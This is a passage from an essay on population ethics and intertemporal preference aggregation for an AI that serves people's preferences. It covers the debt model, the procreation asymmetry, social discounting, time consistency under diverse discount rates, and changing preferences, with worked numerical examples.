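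The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to go on living, new preferences created to replace that desire couldn't outweigh it too. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, replies in *Taking Life* (2011) that creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. They may take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but they do so because they already want the pleasure of eating it.

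The procreation asymmetry started as a view about creating people. Most of us think it is wrong to create a child who will live in misery for a year or two and then die, but don't think anyone has a duty to create a child because the child would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". In 1989 the political theorist Brian Barry applied this idea to desires, suggesting that one can be for satisfying the desires people have and neutral about giving them new desires that will be satisfied.

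Dietz mentions Johann Frick's 2020 account of the asymmetry as a possible model for desires. Frick explains the asymmetry by conditional reasons. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but that gives you no reason to make promises just so you can keep them. But if you know you would break a promise, you have a reason not to make it. Similarly, your reason to see that a child's life goes well depends on there being a child. Having no child satisfies that reason as fully as having a happy one, and having a miserable child violates it.

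The table shows how much each of the two projects adds to the world according to each view. For the asymmetry, the table counts a package of wants only if its overall balance is negative.

| Way of counting | Ana's tea, 98 met | Bea's life, 98 met | Ana's tea, 10 met | Bea's life, 10 met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied wants add value | 98 − 2 = +96 | +96 | 10 − 90 = −80 | −80 |
| Antifrustrationism | −2 | −2 | −90 | −90 |
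| Debt | −100 + 98 = −2 | −2 | −100 + 10 = −90 | −90 |
| Asymmetry | 0 | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| Ranking of whole lives | Ask Ana | Nobody to ask | Ask Ana | Nobody to ask |

The first four rows give the same results for Ana and Bea because those results depend only on the wants. The debt model and antifrustrationism always give the same total. The asymmetry gives 0 in the good version only because the 98 satisfied wants offset the other 2 before the rule for what counts is applied. If that rule were applied to each want separately, it would count only the 2 and give the same answer as antifrustrationism. Weighing a whole life at once seems natural for Bea, but it is much less clear which wants should be weighed together for Ana, since the machine could have given her any one of those mornings' wants without the rest.

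### Debts that nobody can repay

According to antifrustrationism, a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never existing, and a single unmet wish makes it worse. So it would be better if Bea, who gets 98 percent of what she wants, never existed. Singer sees the same problem with the debt model. Even the best life anyone can hope for leaves a small debt, so it would have been better if none of us had been born. He compares a universe without sentient life to one in which billions of people lead rich and full lives, and *empty universe* points out that the debt model ranks the lifeless one first. Dietz reports that Fehige is willing to accept these implications.

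The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that an antifrustrationist can still regard an existing person's early death as bad, since it may frustrate preferences and ruin lifelong projects. The view also counts living people's desires to have children and for humanity to continue. If Bea's parents' desire for a child has a combined strength of 30, her absence would create 30 units of frustration and her existence would create 2, so a machine that counted only frustration would let them have her. But its reason for doing so would depend entirely on what other people want, as it does for future people on the indirect view.

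Singer credits the model with explaining some non-identity cases. If a woman could have a healthier child by waiting three months, the model implies that she should wait, because the healthier child is likely to leave a smaller debt. But the model counts only unmet wants, which can lead to the wrong conclusion. A machine following it would prefer a child with 10 wants, 1 of them unmet, to a child with 1,000 wants, 2 of them unmet, because the first child leaves a debt of 1 and the second a debt of 2.

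A designer could treat the debt as repaid once a life satisfies, say, 95 percent of its wants, and Bea's good life would then meet that threshold. But her preferences give no reason to set it at 95 percent rather than 99, and that choice determines whether her existence counts as a loss, much as the choice of a critical level does.

Singer also counts things such as happiness, love and knowledge as good whether or not anyone wants them. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that this defeats the purpose of the debt model, which was to show that new people can't replace existing ones. Suppose Bea's life contains 2 units of unmet wants and 40 units of happiness. If happiness can outweigh frustration, creating her is a gain of 38. Killing Luis would frustrate a desire to live worth 50 and prevent 40 units of happiness, a loss of 90, but creating three people like Bea would more than make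 up for it with a gain of 114. If happiness can never outweigh frustration, creating new people can't make up for killing Luis, but Bea's 2 units of unmet wants make it wrong to create her. The dilemma doesn't depend on these invented numbers.

McMahan also thinks the debt model misdescribes most of what people want. He accepts it for thirst, which matters only because the thirsty person is going to stay alive. Other desires, like the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to stay alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams called these categorical. McMahan argues that because we are born with no desires, nobody's life could contain anything positively good, at least as far as preferences go, if acquiring and satisfying a desire only took a person below zero and back. People also enjoy pursuing what they want, and McMahan cites Bertrand Russell, who thought that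 lacking some of the things you want is an essential part of happiness.

This is the best argument against counting only frustration, and it suggests a reasonable dividing line. The drug, the tea and the marshmallows add nothing, while a new friendship or vocation can make a life better. But the line gives limited protection against a machine seeking a high score, since it could plant a vocation as easily as a craving. McMahan also requires that the person keep a high degree of psychological continuity. That would rule out replacing most of Ana's concerns at once, but it is less clear whether it would rule out replacing them one at a time.

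### Can a happy life count for nothing?

The asymmetry avoids the gloomy result by giving Bea's good life a value of 0, but this can't mean that her life is exactly as good as her absence. If a life for her with a balance of +96 and one with a balance of +50 were each exactly as good as her absence, then by transitivity they would be exactly as good as each other, yet the first is plainly better. Antifrustrationism avoids this contradiction because it treats only a perfectly satisfied life as exactly as good as none, but it then has to treat every other life as worse than none.

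Handfield (2011), in *Absent Desires*, avoids the contradiction by holding that a satisfied desire and an absent one are incommensurate rather than equal. This leaves a gap in the ranking like those Eckersley considered, so both of Bea's possible lives can be incommensurate with her absence while one is still better than the other. Broome worries that views like this lead to what he calls greedy neutrality. If adding Bea is neither better nor worse, then adding Bea and taking a little from Luis may also be neither better nor worse, so that her neutral existence offsets his real loss. Handfield argues that his view avoids this problem.

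Conditional reasons lead to a different pattern. If the choice is between no Bea and Bea at +50, either is permissible. If Bea at +96 is also possible, creating her at +50 is wrong, because anyone who creates her should give her the better life, but not creating her is still permissible. A machine with a utility function can't follow this pattern, because the number the function gives an outcome doesn't change with the alternatives. No Bea and Bea at +50 would need equal numbers in the first choice and different numbers in the second.

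A designer could fit the pattern into one ranking by treating anything that is wrong in some choice as worse than everything permissible in that choice. Not creating Bea then ranks above creating her at +50. But it also ranks above creating her at +96 if a life at +97 is possible, and likewise above any life that could be better, so the designer ends up close to antifrustrationism. A machine that respects the asymmetry probably has to give up either a complete ranking or a fixed one, and therefore the second premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

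Conditional reasons may also just restate the asymmetry rather than explain it. *Against conditional beneficence* reproduces one statement of the view, on which a person can supply a reason against a world only if she exists in that world. Bea's absence then wrongs nobody, while her misery would supply a reason not to create her. The essay replies that her flourishing could just as well supply a reason in favor of the world in which she flourishes. This reply seems right as far as it goes. The condition determines in which worlds Bea's interests matter, but it doesn't explain why they can only count against those worlds.

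Another essay, *conditional interests asymmetries and ea priorities*, supplies the missing premise, that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to create them. Someone who already finds the drug case and the asymmetry convincing will probably accept this premise, but anyone who thinks a friend gains from a new hobby will think it assumes the conclusion it is meant to support.

### Ana can refuse

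McMahan thinks the two cases should get the same verdict. If it is good to create and satisfy a desire in an existing person, he argues, it should also be good to do so by creating the person who will have the desire. That follows if the value lies in the satisfied desires themselves, but not if a benefit has to leave somebody better off than they would otherwise have been. Ana can be better off with a hobby she loves than without it, but if Bea had never been created, there would be no worse-off Bea to compare her with. So someone can consistently welcome new desires in existing people and stay neutral about creating new people.

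One can also consistently reject the drug and accept creating Bea. Parfit stipulates that the desires the drug creates bring no pleasure and that the victim objects both before and after being drugged. Bea's life may be full of pleasure, and there was no earlier Bea on whom her wants were forced. Rejecting the drug is therefore weak evidence against creating her.

Dietz imagines a hypnotist who is going to make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Once she wants the book, getting it benefits her, and a friend who knows about the hypnosis in advance would benefit her by ordering a copy now. Dietz thinks both claims are hard to deny, even for someone who thinks the hypnosis itself does her no good. He constructs a rule that might seem to cover both cases, which excludes a desire only when its existence depends on what the person making the judgment does at that moment. Under this rule,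 the friend can count the woman's desire, but the hypnotist can't count it as a benefit he is giving her.

The rule works fairly well for a machine in the tea case. The machine gets no credit for making Ana want tea, but must supply it once she does. But Dietz sees serious drawbacks. How well someone's life is going would depend on who is asking and when, and the hypnotist could look back on the hypnosis as a benefit. The more influence the machine has, the fewer preferences it would count. Nearly everything that people beside the reservoir will want in eighty years depends on whether the machine recommends the dam, so it would have to disregard almost all of those wants. And if it disregarded all of Bea's wants because her existence is up to the machine, it would have no objection to creating her with 90 of them unmet. For people it creates, then, the rule has to exclude satisfied wants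 and keep frustrated ones, which brings back the asymmetry and its problems.

Ana's preferences about how she herself should change separate the cases better. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, in exchange for greater well-being over her lifetime. She may refuse because she wants to stay attached to them, and the essay suggests that taking the pill could then be worse for her. Dietz discusses a similar case, in which an athlete can keep chasing Olympic success with mixed results or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dietz allows that an athlete who refuses may be staying true to himself, but thinks a large enough gain in satisfaction could outweigh that reason if satisfied desires add to well-being. A machine that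 serves Ana's ranking of whole lives doesn't have to weigh staying true to herself and satisfaction separately, because her ranking already reflects how much she cares about each.

No such ranking exists for Bea before she is born. Once alive, she may rank her life above many others she might have had, but, like Ana, she can't rank it against never having existed. The two cases can therefore be judged differently. A machine can refuse to raise its score by giving Ana wants she would rather not have, without committing to any view about how many people there should be. That question depends on the choice of a population rule and its zero point.

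But some people who already exist, such as newborns, have no ranking of whole lives either. A newborn's parents will give her many wants she never asked for, such as a taste for certain foods and a love of certain people, and she would be much worse off if they didn't. A machine that helped raise her would have no ranking to consult, and it would be helping to form the one she eventually has.

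## Whether later people and later years should weigh less

The sums for the island gave a unit of well-being the same weight whether it came this year or a century from now. Many economists would multiply the later units by a discount factor. If they do so only because the units come later, they are applying a pure time preference. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, a family living beside Ana's reservoir in eighty years has about one eleventh of the weight of a family living there today, and one person today has as much weight as about four million people in five hundred years.

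### Growth and the risk that nobody will be there

People also discount the future because they expect their descendants to be richer. If Ana's grandchildren have twice her income, an extra hundred dollars will probably do less for them than for her. Economists combine this effect with pure time preference in a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate for money = pure rate + elasticity × growth rate.

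The elasticity measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1 and incomes grow by 2 percent a year, the formula gives a discount rate for money of 2 percent a year even when the pure rate is zero. If incomes fall, the growth term becomes negative and money for later people counts for more. A preference-based machine adds up utilities, not dollars. Its utility functions already reflect how the value of extra money changes with income, so a further discount for growth would count that effect twice.

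Another reason is that later people may never exist. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a school of thought, going back to Ramsey, that accepts a discount only for the risk that a calamity will stop a project's benefits from arriving. The paper argues that this risk belongs in the estimate of the benefits themselves, much as lenders allow for borrowers who default. That seems right for a machine that already works with probabilities. If it estimates a 90 percent chance that anyone will live beside the reservoir in eighty years, it can multiply their utility by 0.9. Building a stronger dam might raise that figure to 0.95, a change that a fixed discount factor wouldn't reflect.

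The pure rate remains, and it can determine which policy is recommended. Feng and Ke recount an example in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018). Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change used a pure rate close to zero and recommended strong, immediate action. William Nordhaus replied that the conclusion fails with a market rate instead.

### The case for equal weight

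Sidgwick held that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people exist makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible. Their view is easiest to accept for harms. The badly built school roof hurts the girl forty years later as much as it would have hurt a child on opening day. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, the builder could have counted her injury at about 30 percent of its full weight.

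Equal weight can require large sacrifices, though. Suppose the ten islanders could raise the well-being of all 1,000 people in every later generation by 0.01 units. That adds 10 units per generation, so after 1,000 generations it makes up for a loss of 1,000 units by each of the ten. If the generations never end, it makes up for any loss. Like the number of future people, this is a better reason to limit sacrifices than to discount, because a discount factor both excuses people from helping their distant descendants and lets them seriously harm those descendants for a small gain.

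### Infinitely many generations

A different objection is mathematical. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans studied rankings of endless sequences of utility, with one number for each generation. He showed that a ranking that meets a few standard conditions must sometimes be impatient, meaning that it prefers the higher of two utilities to come earlier. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy the Pareto condition, treat generations equally and also be continuous, which means that tiny changes in utility never reverse a clear preference. Equal treatment here requires only that swapping the utilities of two generations leaves a sequence equally good.

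Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without requiring continuity, no function that assigns a number to each infinite sequence of generations' utilities can satisfy both the Pareto condition and equal treatment. This holds even if every generation's utility is either 0 or 1.

1. Give each generation its own fraction between 0 and 1, using up all the fractions. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let sequence A<sub>r</sub> give utility 1 to the generations whose fraction is below r, and 0 to the others. Let B<sub>r</sub> be the same sequence with one more generation raised to 1.
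2. By the Pareto condition, B<sub>r</sub> gets a higher number than A<sub>r</sub>, so there is a gap between their two numbers.
3. Take any s larger than r. After at most one swap, every generation with utility 1 in B<sub>r</sub> also has it in A<sub>s</sub>, and infinitely many others have it there too. So A<sub>s</sub> gets a higher number than B<sub>r</sub>, and the gaps for r and s don't overlap.
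4. Every gap contains a fraction that lies in no other gap. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

A machine with a utility function needs the kind of number that Basu and Mitra ruled out. Complete rankings that satisfy both conditions exist without such numbers, but later work by Luc Lauwers and William Zame showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so nobody could program one. A designer could accept a ranking with gaps, as Eckersley recommends for other reasons, or give up equal treatment by discounting later generations. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, the first 459 generations hold 99 percent of the total weight.

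None of this shows that later people matter less. The theorems assume infinitely many generations, and for any finite number a plain sum satisfies both conditions. If each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected number of generations is 1,000, and the machine can add up expected utilities without any pure time preference. The difficulty returns only if the machine gives some probability to a future that never ends. That is a problem for decision theory, but a poor reason to give a later family beside the reservoir one eleventh of the weight of an earlier one.

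### Discounting your own later years

Suppose Ana would rather have 10 units of enjoyment at forty than 13 at sixty. A machine has a fairly good reason to go along with this, because her ranking of whole lives already includes her impatience, and she is the person who will lose by it. When a generation discounts its successors, other people lose by it. Parfit's doubts about how closely a person is tied to a distant self weaken this contrast but don't remove it, because Ana at sixty will at least remember being forty and will have had the 10 units.

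Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, show how to separate discounting within a person's life from discounting between generations. They imagine a nation that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens favor a high discount rate between generations and others a low one, and in each period the living decide how much to extract. A planner who wants to be fair to everyone can use each citizen's private discount factor to value that citizen's own lifetime from birth. The planner then adds up these values using weights based on ethical judgment, ignoring citizens' opinions about how much later generations should count.

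In the reservoir case, Ana's impatience would affect how the machine trades her forties against her sixties, but not the weight it gives somebody born in 2080, whose own impatience would start to count in that year. Millner and Heal admit that this asks a lot of living people, who must set aside their own views about the future. It is also paternalistic toward those who take pleasure now in expecting their descendants to do well. Anyone who takes the indirect view of future people will reject the proposal, because on that view future people can rely only on the opinions that the proposal discards.

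But the indirect view can leave distant descendants destitute. *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) models families in which parents care about their children and only the individuals themselves can observe how their needs vary. If the planner counts only the first generation's welfare, including its concern for its children, the efficient policy makes inequality grow without limit and drives everyone's consumption toward zero over the generations.

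Economists still disagree about how the two kinds of discounting are related. In 2015 Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber divided the social discount rate into one part for trade-offs within a life and another for trade-offs between people, and argued that market interest rates are largely irrelevant over long periods. Others have concluded the opposite. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) addresses a related question about economies whose members differ.

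### Averaging a patient person and an impatient one

A machine that accepts how each person discounts the future still has to combine their different discount rates. People differ in patience for ordinary reasons. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an analysis of Canadian couples that suggests the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50 percent more remaining years of life than he can, which gives her more reason to save.

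Suppose Ana and Luis share a fund for village festivals. Ana has a discount factor of 0.9 a year and Luis one of 0.5, and both enjoy any given festival equally. The machine gives them equal weight, so it averages their discounted weights for each year. A festival this year has a combined weight of 1, one next year (year 1) has a weight of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and one the year after (year 2) has a weight of (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The fund can pay for either a festival in year 1 worth 10 units to each of them or a bigger one in year 2 worth 13.5 units to each.

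| When and how the machine decides | 10 units in year 1 | 13.5 units in year 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, equal weights | 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 | 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.155 | Wait |
| Year 1, equal weights again | 10 | 13.5 × 0.7 = 9.45 | Take the 10 |
| Year 1, original weights carried forward | 10 | 13.5 × 0.757 = 10.22 | Wait |

In year 0 the machine plans to wait for the bigger festival. A year later it applies the same rule and spends the money at once, although it has learned nothing new. This is time inconsistency, and it doesn't come from either person the machine serves. In both years, Ana wants to wait and Luis wants the earlier festival.

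The reversal happens because Luis cares so little about anything two years away that Ana largely decides how the machine ranks distant options, while he has a full say over whatever is about to happen. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the preferences of people who share the same tastes but differ in patience has this bias toward the present. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined weight of a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t), or 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Psychologists use the same curve to describe impulsive individuals. A machine that watched a household's spending could therefore mistake two people who never change their minds for one impulsive person.

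A machine that can't stop itself from reconsidering could at least predict that it will. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) develops this approach for groups deciding when to stop something. In the festival example, the machine would predict in year 0 that it would never wait, so it would accept the smaller festival and a value of 7.0 instead of 7.155.

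### Which conditions conflict

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers more than weighted sums. It applies to people who all experience the same sequence of outcomes and who each discount at a constant rate, but not all at the same rate. Any smooth collective utility function that is time consistent and agrees with every unanimous preference must then follow one person and ignore everyone else. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version, also shows that voting doesn't solve the problem, because non-dictatorial voting methods lead to intransitive decisions.

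Zuber (2011), in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, reaches a similar result for people who live through several periods. The social ranking can be stationary and satisfy the Pareto condition only if each person's utility is a sum over separate periods, everyone has the same constant discount rate, and the planner adds up utilities. In another article, *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Zuber shows that a ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition can be time consistent and independent of the past only if people's utilities are additive and the planner uses a weighted sum of them. If the ranking must also be stationary, everyone must again have the same discount rate. Zuber thinks real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions.

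"Stationary" has a narrower meaning here than in Russell's account of one person's preferences. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Time consistency means that the plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow.
- Time invariance means that the planner ranks what lies ahead by the same rule at every date.
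- Stationarity concerns a single date. If the planner prefers one option to another, it still prefers it when both move later by the same amount.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Someone with a constant discount factor has all three, so that person's choices can't show which of them matters. An average of people with different factors isn't stationary, as the festivals show, so it can't be both time consistent and time invariant. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, which is why they found that only a dictator could meet it. A planner who gives up time invariance can keep to a plan without ignoring anyone.

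Millner and Heal apply the same distinction to Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, in which people made decisions for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these decision-makers showed a bias toward the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But they made only one-off choices and were never asked to reconsider a plan later. The experiments therefore show that people's choices for a group aren't stationary, but they don't test whether people would abandon their plans.

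### Sticking to the plan gives the patient more power

Millner and Heal also show that, to keep to the plan, the planner must multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor in every period. The planner can then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. By year 1, Ana's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45 and Luis's from 0.5 to 0.25, which rescale to 64 and 36 percent. With those weights, the combined factor for one year's delay is 0.757, and the machine still waits for the bigger festival. Ana gains power over time, much as the better forecaster does in Critch's rule for people who disagree about the facts. She has 76 percent of the weight after two years, 95 percent after five and 99.7 percent after ten.

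Millner and Heal give an example in which this seems right, though it looks unfair to Luis. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at sixty and split it equally. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who applied the same rule afresh when they were seventy would give the sisters equal claims despite their unequal savings, and would take some of Bertha's money for Ada to spend. Most people would say Ada has already had her share. The shrinking weight reflects this because it is equivalent to giving each sister a constant weight and counting her utility over the whole period since the inheritance.

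The defense depends on Ada being the same person throughout. Suppose Luis dies after ten years and leaves a son who is just as impatient. If the son inherits his father's weight, he has 0.3 percent of the say because of festivals he never attended. Carried-forward weights therefore suit a fixed group of people much better than successive generations. Millner and Heal expect that in practice each generation will apply its own rule afresh, since the people who made the earlier plan are no longer there to defend it, but they don't claim that generations should do this. Their fair planner for the oil avoids the problem by starting each person's discounting at birth.

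### Including later generations in the Pareto condition

Feng and Ke keep a constant discount factor but change the Pareto condition. In theorems like Jackson and Yariv's, that condition requires the planner to prefer a plan whenever everyone in the current generation prefers it. Feng and Ke require this only when everyone in every later generation prefers it too. If all living people want to ruin the environment for their own benefit, the planner may refuse, because later people would object.

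In the model, each person lives for one period, cares about what happens in later periods, and has one child with the same tastes and discount factor. The planner uses a single discount factor δ and gives some weight to every person in every generation. Suppose there are finitely many generations, and that Ana's family has a discount factor of 0.9 and Luis's has 0.5.

If both families have the same tastes about what happens within a period, the planner can satisfy the new condition with any δ above 0.5, the factor of the less patient family. If their tastes are independent, meaning that neither family's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's, δ has to be above 0.9. To see why, suppose the planner gives Ana weight a. Since a constant discount factor applies to everything, the planner's weight on her family's tastes must fall from a to aδ in the next period. Ana's own concern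 for that period supplies 0.9a. The remainder, a(δ − 0.9), must come from the weight the planner gives her daughter's preferences, and it is positive only if δ is greater than 0.9.

With δ at 0.95, Ana's daughter gets a direct weight of 0.05 times her mother's, and Luis's son gets 0.45 times his father's. Each child's direct weight makes up for the concern the parent lacks, so the two together equal the weight the planner intended. This solves the double counting that arises when a machine adds future people's preferences to living people's affection for them.

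The theorem also holds for people who don't discount at a constant rate, provided there are enough generations. It holds for an endless future too, if δ is also below 1. Feng and Ke conclude that a pure rate near zero is justifiable. But their result only sets a minimum for the discount factor. In this example, a factor of 0.91 would also satisfy it, and would give people ten periods from now about 39 percent of the weight of those alive today. The minimum is also strangely sensitive to small differences in taste. If the two families' tastes go from identical to very slightly different, it jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, and in a large society it depends on the single most patient family. The model also assumes a fixed list of families, so it doesn't apply when the machine's choice determines who will be born.

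In a supplement, Feng and Ke treat the later generations as one person's later selves. Their theorem then implies that a machine that gives some weight to Ana at every age must be more patient than she is at any age. The theorem simply assumes that her later selves should get this weight.

### Why the machine needs a memory

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, brings these results to machine learning. Designers usually train an agent with a reward that depends only on its current situation and action. Such a reward is called Markovian, and the agent needs no record of how it got there. Pitis considers combining several preferences that each fit this pattern but may have different discount factors, and asks for a combined preference that

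1. obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms,
2. makes plans it will still want to carry out later,
3. is indifferent between two options whenever all the people are, and
4. works for any set of such preferences and lets each of them make a difference.

With at least three different courses of action, no combined preference of the usual kind meets all four conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the machine must use a weighted sum with fixed weights. When Luis finds two plans equally good and Ana doesn't, only Ana's preference affects how the machine compares them, so it has to discount as she does. When only Luis prefers one plan to the other, it has to discount as he does, and it can't do both.

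Pitis illustrates the danger with an agent that wants both to work and to play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever has a total value of 1.00 and working forever 3.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow, so if it picks the best plan each day, it keeps putting off work and ends up playing forever, which is the worst outcome.

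The solution is to let the reward depend on history. The agent keeps one extra number for each objective, recording how far its weight has shrunk. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. These weights are Millner and Heal's carried-forward weights in a form that a learning algorithm can use. The impossibility would also disappear if designers imposed one discount factor on everybody, a possibility Pitis leaves open, but the machine would then no longer serve the preferences people have.

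Memory can serve fairness in other ways too. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten meals, it counts how often each friend has had their favorite kind of food. It tries to maximize the product of all these counts, as if each friend at each check were a separate person. The assistant can please everyone over a series of bookings, though not with any single one, if it remembers whose turn it is.

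Pitis recognizes that an agent that always keeps to its original plan gives complete control to whoever was there at the start. As a compromise, he proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the carried-forward weights with fresh ones so that early preferences gradually lose influence. In his example, the agent's preferences shift over ten periods toward wanting to play occasionally. If 98 percent of the old weights carry over in each period, the agent works for fifty periods after its first day of play and then starts playing every tenth period, in line with its later preferences. By the first period's standards, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for keeping to the first plan forever and 2.635 for starting afresh in every period.

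In this case the first decision-maker gives up almost nothing by letting later preferences take over, because that decision-maker discounts the future and cares very little about what happens after fifty periods. Somebody who cared as much about the next century as about the next year would lose far more. The compromise also works only for choices the agent can revisit, such as whether to work or play, and not for building a dam.

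## Which of a person's earlier and later preferences should count

A discount factor determines how much Ana's later years count, but not whether to judge them by her tastes at thirty or at sixty. *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always tries to fit together and satisfy desires from every period of that life. But when those desires conflict, a machine acting for Ana needs a rule for choosing between them, and there are five main candidates.

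1. Follow the present: choose the option that ranks highest by the preferences the person has at the moment of choice.
2. Honor the past: if the person once formed a preference about what should happen now, carry it out, even if the person has since dropped it.
3. Defer to the future: choose the option that ranks highest by the preferences the person will have once the choice has taken effect.
4. Let each self decide about its own time: the preferences held in a given year settle what happens in that year and have no say over other years.
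5. Add up the selves: multiply each self's utility by a weight, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose Ana, at thirty, has to choose between two jobs and can't switch later. For the first ten years she will keep her present tastes and rate job A at 10 a year and job B at 0. Then her tastes will change, and for the next thirty years she will rate her job at 2 a year if she took A, or 6 a year if she took B.

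| Rule | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the present | 10 | 0 | A |
| Defer to the future | 2 | 6 | B |
| Add up, equal weight per self | 10 + 2 = 12 | 0 + 6 = 6 | A |
| Add up, weight by years | 100 + 60 = 160 | 0 + 180 = 180 | B |
| Add up, weight by years, discount factor 0.97 a year | 117 | 88 | A |

The other two rules don't apply here, because Ana has no earlier wish about the job to honor, and her selves can each decide about their own time only if she can change jobs after ten years.

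Giving each self equal weight is hard to defend because the result depends on how one counts the selves. If her last thirty years contain three selves of ten years each, all with the same tastes, the totals become 16 for A and 18 for B, and the choice flips. Weighting by years avoids this, since splitting a self in two doesn't change the total.

Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* argues that a desire should count for more the longer it is held. Suppose Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and long afterward a wall must be painted one color. Alice wanted it yellow for both hours, while Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Yellow would give Alice everything she wanted, but blue or green would give Bob only half. Ignoring duration would make all three colors equally good, since each satisfies one desire, and would therefore reward Bob for changing his mind.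 Bostrom instead divides each life into one-minute stages and counts 120 for yellow, 60 for blue and 60 for green. If Bob's favorite shade had drifted gradually from blue to green, counting desires without regard to duration would credit him with infinitely many, enough to outweigh the desires of a thousand people like Alice.

That is a good argument for weighting by time if one is going to add up desires at all. It doesn't settle how to compare the strength of desires held at different times, a question Bostrom sets aside. The choice of scale matters here, as it did for the walker and the sailor. Adding 1 to every rating Ana's later self would give after taking A raises A's total to 190 and reverses the result.

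### A spell, a promise and a roller coaster

Russell illustrates preference change with the legend of Ulysses. The Sirens sang so beautifully that sailors steered toward them and died on the rocks. Ulysses wanted to hear the song, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he later begged to be released. *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats it as obvious that he wanted the crew to respect the preferences he had at the start.

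If Ulysses's crew followed his present preferences, they would untie him as soon as he begged. Most of the other rules would keep him tied. His earlier orders require it, and a few minutes of longing count for little against the decades he might still live. Even if each self decides only about its own time, the bewitched Ulysses has no authority to demand something that would take away all his later years. The legend therefore counts against obeying whatever a person wants at the moment, but it helps little in choosing among the remaining rules. It is also an easy case because a spell produced the later preference.

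In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he does ask, she should regard him as no longer really himself. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

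The wife should refuse the older man's request if his past preferences take priority, but agree if his present ones do. If he was a socialist for ten years and will hold his later view for forty, weighting by years favors the older man unless the young man's wish was more than four times as strong. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that she had made her promise to the young man and that the older man couldn't release her from it. But her promise may bind her whichever preferences matter most, and the peasants' need for the land is another reason to refuse. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a case without a promise to someone else. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.

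The philosopher Richard Brandt's example supports the opposite view. A six-year-old boy wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but by fifty he has lost all interest. Hardly anyone thinks he has a reason to ride one, however much he wanted to at six.

The heir's wish seems to have more claim on us than the boy's. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, takes from Parfit a distinction that explains most of the difference. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. The boy presumably wants the ride on the assumption that he will still enjoy it, so once he stops enjoying such rides, there is no desire left to honor. Ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. A machine could often find out which kind of desire a person has by asking, "Would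 you still want this if you had stopped caring about it?"

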